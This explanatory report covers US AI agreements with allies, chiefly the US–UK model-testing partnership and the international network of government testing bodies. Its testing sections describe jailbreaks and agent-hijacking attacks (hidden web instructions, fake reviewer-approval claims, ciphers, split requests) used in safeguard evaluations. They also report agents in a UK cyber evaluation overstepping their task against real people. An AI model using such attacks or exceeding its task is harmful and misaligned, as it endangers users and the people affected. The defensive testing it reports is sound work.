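# US agreements with allies on AI safety, surveillance and security

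## What the United States signs with its allies, and what force it has

Since 2020 the United States has made arrangements with friendly governments on artificial intelligence, covering the testing of advanced models, the security of AI systems, military uses of AI, surveillance technology, and the supply chains that AI depends on. Most are political promises rather than treaties and are not binding under international law. Since the change of administration in January 2025, the governments involved have renamed, suspended or abandoned several of them.

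A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. For example, testers might measure whether it can find and exploit flaws in software, or how easily a user's prompts can get around its safeguards. An *AI safety institute* is a government body that runs such tests on advanced models and develops methods for them, though some of these bodies now use other names. An *export control* is a legal rule that requires government permission before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. It can cover AI chips, as well as technical knowledge that a company shares with a foreign national inside the United States.

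### The legal forms

In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states. American lawyers use the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate has consented (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). They call any other binding agreement an executive agreement. The United States also signs many non-binding instruments, which state intentions but create no legal duties.

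| Form | Who makes it | Part played by Congress | Does it bind? | How a later president can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | An executive official signs, the president ratifies | Two-thirds of the Senate must consent | Yes | Disputed: the Constitution is silent |
| Executive agreement | The president, the State Department or another agency | Ranges from a vote of both houses to none | Yes | Usually alone, unless a statute or treaty behind it sets limits |
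| Memorandum of understanding | Usually a department or agency | None, if non-binding | Depends on the substance | Alone, if non-binding |
| Joint statement | Leaders, ministers or heads of agencies | None | Normally no | Alone, by disowning it or ceasing to act on it |
| Political declaration | One or more governments draft it, others endorse it | None | No | Alone, by withdrawing the endorsement |

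Most of the binding agreements on this list are executive agreements. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that these make up more than 90% of all US international agreements. Congress can approve an executive agreement that the president has already signed, or authorize a whole class in advance, as it did in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, a law on data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. The president can also make an agreement under an existing treaty. Congress has no vote on an agreement that rests on the president's constitutional powers alone, which lawyers call a sole executive agreement.

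The rules for leaving an agreement are less settled than those for entering one. Some commentators argue that ending a treaty is like repealing a statute and needs both houses of Congress. Others compare it to dismissing an official whom the Senate confirmed, which a president can often do alone. Congress has ended treaties directly by legislation only once, in 1798, when it declared four treaties with France no longer binding. In 2018 the Justice Department concluded that President Trump could leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Congress had approved by statute, without a vote because the statute did not restrict withdrawal. No court tested that opinion, since a new trade agreement replaced the old one. Hardly anyone disputes that a president can end sole executive agreements and non-binding instruments alone, since a president can make them alone.

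Memorandums of understanding cause the most confusion, because the title doesn't determine whether a text is legally binding. Under the State Department's rules, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), officials decide that by looking at the text's substance and whether the parties meant to be legally bound. If a text names no governing law, officials presume that international law governs it, so drafters who want no legal duty do well to say so in the text. Vague wording, such as a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", also counts as evidence that the parties didn't mean to be bound. An agency can make a binding agreement in its own name, but only after consulting the secretary of state.

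Non-binding agreements have no legal force, but Mulligan notes that they can carry real moral and political weight, as the 1975 Helsinki Accords between the Cold War blocs did. As early as 1969, a Senate committee complained about "commitment by accretion", in which presidents repeat a promise until the country feels bound by it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association argues in *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* that a state can endorse a declaration, claim to follow it, and break it with impunity. He is right about the law but slightly overstates the political case. Governments also like non-binding agreements for practical reasons. In a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, the United States praised them for allowing cooperation "with minimal procedural or other requirements". A government can draft, sign and revise such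 a text quickly, without waiting for the Senate, but the next government on either side can drop it just as quickly.

### What the executive must report to Congress

Non-binding instruments need no vote in Congress, and until recently the executive had no general duty to disclose them to it. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the secretary of state to send Congress the texts of executive agreements within 60 days after they entered into force, but it did not cover non-binding instruments. Congress amended the Act in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023.

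The amended text appears in the U.S. Code under *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. Every month, the secretary of state must send the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees a list of all international agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments" concluded in the previous month, with the full text of each and a detailed description of its legal authority. The State Department must also publish the texts on its website, within 120 days of entry into force for binding agreements and at least every 120 days for non-binding instruments. An agency that concludes either kind has 15 days to give the text to the secretary.

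A non-binding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of one of the two committees asks for it in writing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the senior minority member of the Senate committee made such a request in April 2025, for the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people whom the United States had removed. The secretary included it in the report for the following month.

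The Act's exemptions matter a good deal for AI. It excludes any non-binding instrument made or carried out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency, and some legal scholars think this removes a considerable number. A committee cannot obtain these by written request either. The exemption appears to depend on whose authority officials rely on, not on the subject, since the State Department has published the legal authority for a multilateral "Political Understanding" on the military use of AI. Classified texts may go to Congress in an annex that the public does not see. Under the State Department's rules, officials also generally do not submit a statement of general outcomes from a meeting of senior officials if they publish it within 30 days, which probably covers many joint statements.

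Compliance with the reporting rules has been patchy. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, made seven recommendations to the State Department, including that it report more promptly and completely. The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online publication on national security law, has sued the department for publishing texts late or not at all, and on August 31, 2026 a federal court in Washington let most of the case go ahead. The department's descriptions of legal authority also give little detail. The Congressional Research Service found that for every non-binding instrument through July 2026, the department had relied solely on the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs, in the same stock wording. Breaking the reporting rules does not invalidate an instrument.

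### A binding text: the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization that includes most European states and is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States was one of eleven non-member states that joined the negotiations as observers.

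The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) is binding but leaves governments a lot of room. Each party must adopt or keep measures that protect human rights when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. For other private companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

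The United States signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on September 5, 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database shows no US ratification, and without one the convention does not bind the United States. Presidents have traditionally sent human rights agreements to the Senate, so ratification would probably need a two-thirds vote there. The convention is not yet binding on anyone. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, and the Council of Europe specifies that at least three of the five must be member states. Of the 21 signatories, only the European Union, which is not a member state, has ratified it, on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). At least four more ratifications are needed.

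Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes this as a blanket exemption, which is somewhat too strong given the conditions on security activities. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers ordinary law enforcement where national security is not at stake, as well as other uses of a system that also serves security purposes. But the human rights duties in Article 3 bind states anyway, so the convention adds little on security, and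 most of the AI subjects on which Washington works with its allies fall at least partly within the exempt area.

### Who acts for Washington, and why it wants partners

Five parts of the US government do most of this work abroad. The State Department runs diplomacy and handles the reporting to Congress. The Commerce Department issues most export controls on commercial technology and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Pentagon deals with military uses. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, collects foreign communications and helps protect military and classified networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and advises companies that run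 infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. An ally can therefore have several arrangements with Washington under different reporting rules. For example, the Case-Zablocki Act exempts non-binding deals made under NSA authorities, but it covers a non-binding deal between CAISI and a foreign institute if the deal is significant enough or a committee asks for it.

The United States works with allies partly because they face some of the same threats. A model that helps hackers can help them attack London as easily as New York, and an agency that spots an attack first can warn the others. Another reason is that if governments test models in similar ways, their results are easier to compare and developers don't have to satisfy a different method in every country. Sasha Baker, then undersecretary of defense for policy, said in a statement carried by Joint Base San Antonio that the aim in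 military affairs was to advance international norms, build a common understanding and let states exchange good practice.

The other reasons are commercial and strategic. American companies want foreign customers for their chips, models and cloud services, and foreign rules can help or hinder those sales. The United States also competes with China and cannot do so alone in hardware. The most advanced chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan. If those suppliers ignored an American export control, it would mostly shift sales to other sellers.

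### Allies and partners

"Allies" and "partners" differ in law, though officials often use the words together. A treaty ally is a country with which the United States has a mutual defence treaty that the Senate approved. The members of NATO are treaty allies under the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, and so are Australia and the Philippines (1951), South Korea (1953) and Japan (1960) under separate treaties. New Zealand joined the 1951 treaty with Australia, but the United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand in 1986. The United States has continued to share intelligence with it.

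India, Singapore and the Gulf states are partners rather than treaty allies, because the United States has no Senate-approved mutual defence treaty with them. They buy American weapons, host American forces or train with them, and they matter to AI as markets, sources of engineers, ports or investors. The distinction does not determine what form an AI arrangement takes. Japan's defence treaty creates no specific duties about AI, so Japan and India may sign the same non-binding statement, and neither would have any legal obligation under it. But allies tend to have shared secrets and planned jointly with the United States for decades, which makes it easier to exchange sensitive information with them than with newer partners, who still have to earn that trust.

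### The nine cases by date

- **September 2021:** AUKUS, a security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States that includes work on military AI.
- **October 2022:** the US–UK agreement on access to data held in the other country takes effect.
- **February 2023:** the US-led political declaration on military uses of AI.
- **March 2023:** a joint statement against the misuse of commercial spyware, software that secretly takes data from phones and computers.
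- **April 2024:** the US–UK memorandum on testing advanced AI models together.
- **April 2024:** joint guidance on deploying AI securely from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
- **November 2024:** the first meeting of the international network of government AI testing bodies.
- **December 2025:** Pax Silica, a US-led coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI.
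- **June 2026:** the US ban on foreign access to models from the AI developer Anthropic.

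## The US–UK agreement to test advanced AI models together

On April 1, 2024, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and UK technology secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. It set up a partnership between the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, in February 2025). Both governments had announced their institutes only five months earlier, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. UK AISI is part of the UK's science and technology department.

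### What the institutes agreed to do

According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary of the memorandum, the institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including its methods, infrastructure and processes. They also intend to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges, and share information about all their activities. The US Department of Commerce said the partnership would take effect immediately. The two governments also said they would seek similar partnerships with other countries, and they did so that November with a wider network of testing bodies.

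All of these are intentions, and some are modest. The only one with a number is a single joint test of a publicly available model, which the institutes could run without any developer's help. They promised only to explore staff exchanges. The summary lists no commitment on access to unreleased models, although that access became the most valuable part of the partnership.

The institutes promise to share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Developers usually show unreleased models to an institute under an agreement that protects their trade secrets. If a company's agreement with UK AISI forbids sharing results with the US government, the memorandum does not override it.

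In June 2024, Anthropic gave UK AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before release. In an early use of the memorandum, UK AISI tested the model and passed its results to the American institute, which had no access agreement with Anthropic at the time.

### How a joint test before release works

A *pre-deployment test* is an evaluation of a model by an outside body before the developer releases it. For a joint test, the developer has to agree to give both institutes access. In August 2024, the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it receive major new models before and after their release. UK AISI also relies on consent. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Only legislation could give it that power.

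The developer and the testers then agree on what kind of access the testers get. The testers can usually work by sending prompts to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Often they also want a version with weaker safeguards, because a model's refusal to write an attack on a computer network doesn't show whether it could have written one.

Next the institutes choose the risks to test and divide the work. In 2024 they ran separate but complementary tests, each using its own specialists and some of its own private test material. Both times, the tests covered cybersecurity, biology and software development. In much of the testing, the model acts as an *agent*, meaning that software lets it run commands, see the results and try again over many steps. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free program for building and running such tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national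 institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. Inspect is probably the most concrete result so far of the promise to share infrastructure.

Testers compare the scores with those of existing models, because a success rate means little on its own. They give their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The public gets a summary later, if at all. Omitting some details makes sense, because published tests can end up in the next model's training data and published flaws can help attackers.

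### The two joint tests of 2024

The institutes published their first full joint report in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released the month before. On December 18, the AI Security Institute announced a second joint pre-deployment test, of OpenAI's o1, an early example of a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had released o1 about two weeks earlier. Both models are now far behind the most capable ones, so the results matter mainly as a record of how the cooperation worked.

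| Model and task | Institute | Score | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| o1, cyber challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| o1, improving machine-learning models | US | 48% | 49% |

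In the cyber challenges, an agent had to find and exploit a weakness in a deliberately insecure program. In the machine-learning tasks, it had to make a small model faster or more accurate, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best human result. The comparison models differed between the two reports, so the scores are best compared within each row.

The gaps are mostly small. With 40 cyber challenges, the difference between Claude's 32.5% and the best comparison model's 35% is one challenge. The result for o1 is more informative because it solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. Still, its score of 45% has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, if the 40 tasks are treated as a sample of all the similar tasks testers could have set. The institutes called their findings preliminary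 and said they had limited time and resources.

For Claude, the institutes also tested the built-in safeguards. They got past them in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Anthropic had already released the model when these findings were published. The institutes noted that earlier research had found other companies' models vulnerable in the same way.

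### Finding security flaws in 2025

In 2025 the institutes spent more of their time with the companies looking for specific weaknesses, and the published results are more persuasive than the benchmark scores. Most of the details come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which described the work in September 2025. The companies have an interest in making the partnership look good, but they also admitted some embarrassing flaws.

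In one case, CAISI got early access in July 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using them. CAISI then combined the flaws with *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computer that the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

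UK AISI tested the safeguards that are supposed to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unusually deep access, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without the usual refusals, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI made some engineering changes and adjusted what its monitoring system looked for.

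Anthropic let both institutes attack successive versions of its classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. One attack used false claims that human reviewers had already approved the content. Others hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. After one universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on many harmful requests, Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards because a narrow patch would not have been enough.

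Repeated access over months made much of this possible. A short test before a release date would have given the testers little time to learn how the defences worked, and even less to retest them after each repair.

### New names and new mandates

Much of the 2025 work came after both institutes had changed their names and, to some extent, their purposes. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on February 14, 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The research continued with much the same staff and methods. In March 2025, for example, the institute set out an approach to technical solutions for misuse and for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or correct an AI system.

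The American change went further. According to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned, at President Trump's direction, to "reform" the institute into CAISI. Lutnick presented the new body as a break from using national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI became companies' main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems.

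At the end of September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI has been renamed again, evidently because of the order, and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

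NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's current mandate. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses adversaries' AI systems, including whether they contain backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control or manipulate a system). Abroad, it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to secure US dominance of international standards.

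The last task could make the partnership with the UK awkward. UK AISI is not a regulator, so the two bodies can test models together without arguing about law. But *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) reports that calls for AI regulation are growing in Britain. If Parliament required American companies to submit models for testing, CAISI might have to oppose a law that gave its closest partner more power.

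The overlap is still large in practice. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons are on both lists, and testing for them requires much the same skills. The clearest difference is loss of control, which UK AISI names as a research subject but which is not on CAISI's published list of tasks. CAISI has done some related work, such as guidance on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced systems.

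### The joint test of Kimi K3

The institutes published a joint evaluation in July 2026, this time of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run or change the model without the developer's permission. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, giving governments and companies a few days' warning before the planned release of the weights.

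The public could already use Kimi K3, so the institutes didn't need early access from Moonshot. In that sense, the test was closer to the modest 2024 promise than to the work on Claude and o1. The test covered only cybersecurity and had two main parts.

The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In each task, the model tries to turn a known flaw into a working attack. It earns credit for milestones that range from crashing the program, to reading and changing its memory, to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets the attacker run any commands on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which was the most capable public-weight model in cybersecurity as of June 2026. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41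 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

For the second part, the testers used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 computers on four connected networks. A successful attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave the model an initial foothold and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two models had done so in six and seven.

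NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. That seems right, but Kimi K3 made only ten attempts and succeeded once, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The evidence that Kimi K3 trails the best models is stronger than the evidence for any precise estimate of what it could do to a real company.

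CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into a single scale for cyber capability. A 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would have about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's position on this scale is unusually uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model prevented the institutes from running their full set of tests.

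The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The tests therefore measure the difference in the models' abilities, but the practical difference for an ordinary attacker is probably smaller, because they would first have to get past the American models' safeguards.

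The choice of model fits a pattern in what CAISI publishes. NIST lists several assessments of named models since September 2025, and all of the models are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. CAISI may still be testing American models, but outsiders can learn much less about those tests than they could in 2024.

### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The agreements cover evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards, and security research, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers "may" hand over versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, so even companies that have signed keep some choice over how much they show.

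CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. With five companies signed up, CAISI could test models from most of the leading American developers.

These American agreements give UK AISI no rights, and companies have to deal with the British government separately. Microsoft did so at about the same time and announced partnerships with both governments in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. If a developer signs with both institutes, the institutes can plan a joint test. If it signs only with CAISI, UK AISI can get the results from CAISI only if the developer's contract allows CAISI to share them.

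### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The two governments signed the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal on September 18, 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. It is another non-binding memorandum, covering AI, civil nuclear power and quantum technology. The governments said they would cooperate on AI infrastructure, give researchers access to computing power, and promote exports of AI technology from both countries. The deal also includes the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI, which are to work on best practices for measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

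This added little on testing beyond the 2024 memorandum. The change was political, as the Trump administration had endorsed a partnership it inherited from President Biden and changed the stated goal from safety to "secure AI innovation".

But under its text, the deal containing this endorsement would take effect alongside substantive progress on a separate US–UK economic agreement, which the two governments had announced in May 2025. In mid-December 2025, newspapers reported that the US had suspended the technology deal because it was unhappy with the trade talks. American complaints included two issues unrelated to testing AI models: British food standards and Britain's digital services tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. The British government said talks were continuing.

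It is unclear whether Washington has fully lifted the suspension. The partnership between the institutes survived: their testers kept talking to each other, and the institutes tested Kimi K3 together seven months later. They also still had the 2024 memorandum, whose published summary contains no such link to trade. However, the dispute put new joint projects and their governments' political support for the institutes at risk.

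The United States signed similar deals with Japan on October 28, 2025, and with South Korea the next day. Their AI clauses closely follow those in the British deal. In both, the governments favour AI policies that encourage innovation, plan to promote exports of AI technology, and call for CAISI to work with the partner's AI safety institute on measurement and standards and on understanding advanced models.

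CAISI and UK AISI had already jointly tested models before release, so their clause continued that work. The clauses with Japan and South Korea aimed to build a partnership, and neither country's institute had published a comparable pre-deployment test with the Americans. The South Korean deal also gives more weight to the interests of technology companies, including fewer barriers to how they store and host data, a long-standing source of friction between Washington and Seoul. In all three deals, testing is a small part of a commercial relationship. That may protect testing while trade is going well, but the British case shows that testing is at risk when trade relations worsen.

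### When Washington asks companies to wait

In September 2026, it became clear that the British institute depends on American consent. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them (summarized in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

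Anthropic appears to have complied. It gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organizations, not to UK AISI, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had no access. That week, Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models too.

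A senior administration official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous until people have fixed them, and each additional organization with access is another place from which the model could leak. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so the argument supports a short delay much better than a long one. It also doesn't account for the flaws that British testers might find first.

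The official also said that this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That was not the practice in 2024, when both institutes tested Claude and o1 before release.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the interruption lasted 17 days. It did not violate the published summary of the memorandum, because the United States had never promised access. But it followed the June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models, so British officials had two reasons within four months to doubt that access would last.

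In August, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of the work around October 1, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause overlapped with the first week of the White House's request, so the institute could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests that week anyway. A developer could reasonably ask about such an incident before handing over a model with its safeguards removed.

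### Is voluntary testing enough?

Neither institute can stop a release under the agreement. If joint testers found that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, they could warn the developer and their own governments, but the developer would still decide what to do. The memorandum does not require a delay, though other laws might apply. UK AISI has said from the beginning that it does not certify models as safe.

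Outsiders can't easily judge how much this testing matters. The public record includes several cases in which companies fixed flaws the institutes had found, but not how often a company released a model unchanged after testers raised a concern, because nobody has to publish that. The institutes also have a reason to be tactful, since a company that dislikes a report can refuse to cooperate the next time.

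Still, there is a good case for voluntary testing. The institutes began testing within months of their creation, while a law would have taken years. They have also obtained help that might be hard to compel by law, such as prototypes of safeguards and time with the engineers who built them. A developer only meeting a legal duty could hand over the minimum and let its lawyers answer the questions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and OpenAI's one-day repair shows how quickly a willing company can act.

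Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in the United Kingdom, but it would also have trouble enforcing a demand for access to an unreleased model on a computer in California, especially if the US government objected. A British law would help most with companies that want British customers and have no instructions from Washington to refuse, and it would have been much less useful in September 2026.

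That gives the institute a reason to offer something besides early testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it should help build a British industry of independent AI testers, with Inspect as a common tool, and do more research on verifying what AI systems are doing and tracing agents' actions. They want it to keep running pre-deployment tests. But UK AISI could do most of this other work with models that are already public, without needing the White House's approval.

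## The international network of government AI testing bodies

In their 2024 memorandum, the American and British governments said they would look for similar partnerships with other countries. That November, they and eight other members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where government AI testing bodies compare their methods. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In December 2025 the Network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

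The Network has no power over AI developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, order a test or delay a release. Its members also made no binding promises to each other, and their mission statement describes only what they "aim" and "intend" to do.

### The founding in San Francisco

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the Network at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Her department and the State Department hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Network's first chair. At the meeting, Raimondo warned against advancing AI "as quickly as possible, just because we can" without thinking of the consequences, TIME reported.

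NIST's fact sheet on the Network's launch (2024) contains most of what the founders agreed. In the mission statement, the members say they want "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". They chose to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information with countries at all stages of development. They also agreed on criteria for risk assessments that are so general that few governments would object to them: assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

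The founders announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of *synthetic content*, such as fake images and voices made with AI. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The United States offered $3.8 million through USAID, its foreign aid agency, for AI work in partner countries that included synthetic content. The Knight Foundation added $3 million, the AI Safety Fund (which developers and philanthropies finance) $1 million, and the Omidyar Network $250,000. These sums come to about $11.3 million, counting only one year of the Australian and South Korean money. The Trump administration began dismantling USAID two months after the announcement, so it is doubtful that much of the USAID money reached researchers.

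Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the meeting. By the end of the month, Hersey (2024) had asked in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether concerns about the US institute's future would hamper the new cooperation.

### Three joint tests

The members have published three joint tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to identify each member's role in these tests. They found no fourth test by October 2026.

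| Test | Led by | Models | Tasks | Languages | US part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | 14 | Co-led it and ran tests |
| Multilingual and cyber, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests, cyber tasks | 10 | Advised on the cyber tasks |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Unnamed, two in each half | Fraud, data leaks, cyber tasks | 9 | None |

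The testers were mainly studying their own methods, so the scores are weak evidence of whether any of these models was safe. The most useful results are the points on which the testers disagreed.

### How one model got three different scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Good models already solved nearly all of them, which suited a pilot meant to assess the institutes' own testing.

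All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. But the Americans measured 96.4% correct, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The American and British figures have margins of error of about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the 6.5-point gap between the American and Singaporean results.

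The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together and found two causes. One was the limit each team had set on the length of an answer, since a model that reaches the limit may never give its conclusion. The other was *parsing*, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. A program that extracts the wrong part of the text marks a correct solution as wrong. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose by about six percentage points to 96.2%.

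The second benchmark, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Its usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gave). If the right answer is "1066" and the model writes "in 1066", precision is 0.5 because one of the two words is right, and recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. Telling the model to use as few words as possible can therefore raise its score without improving its comprehension.

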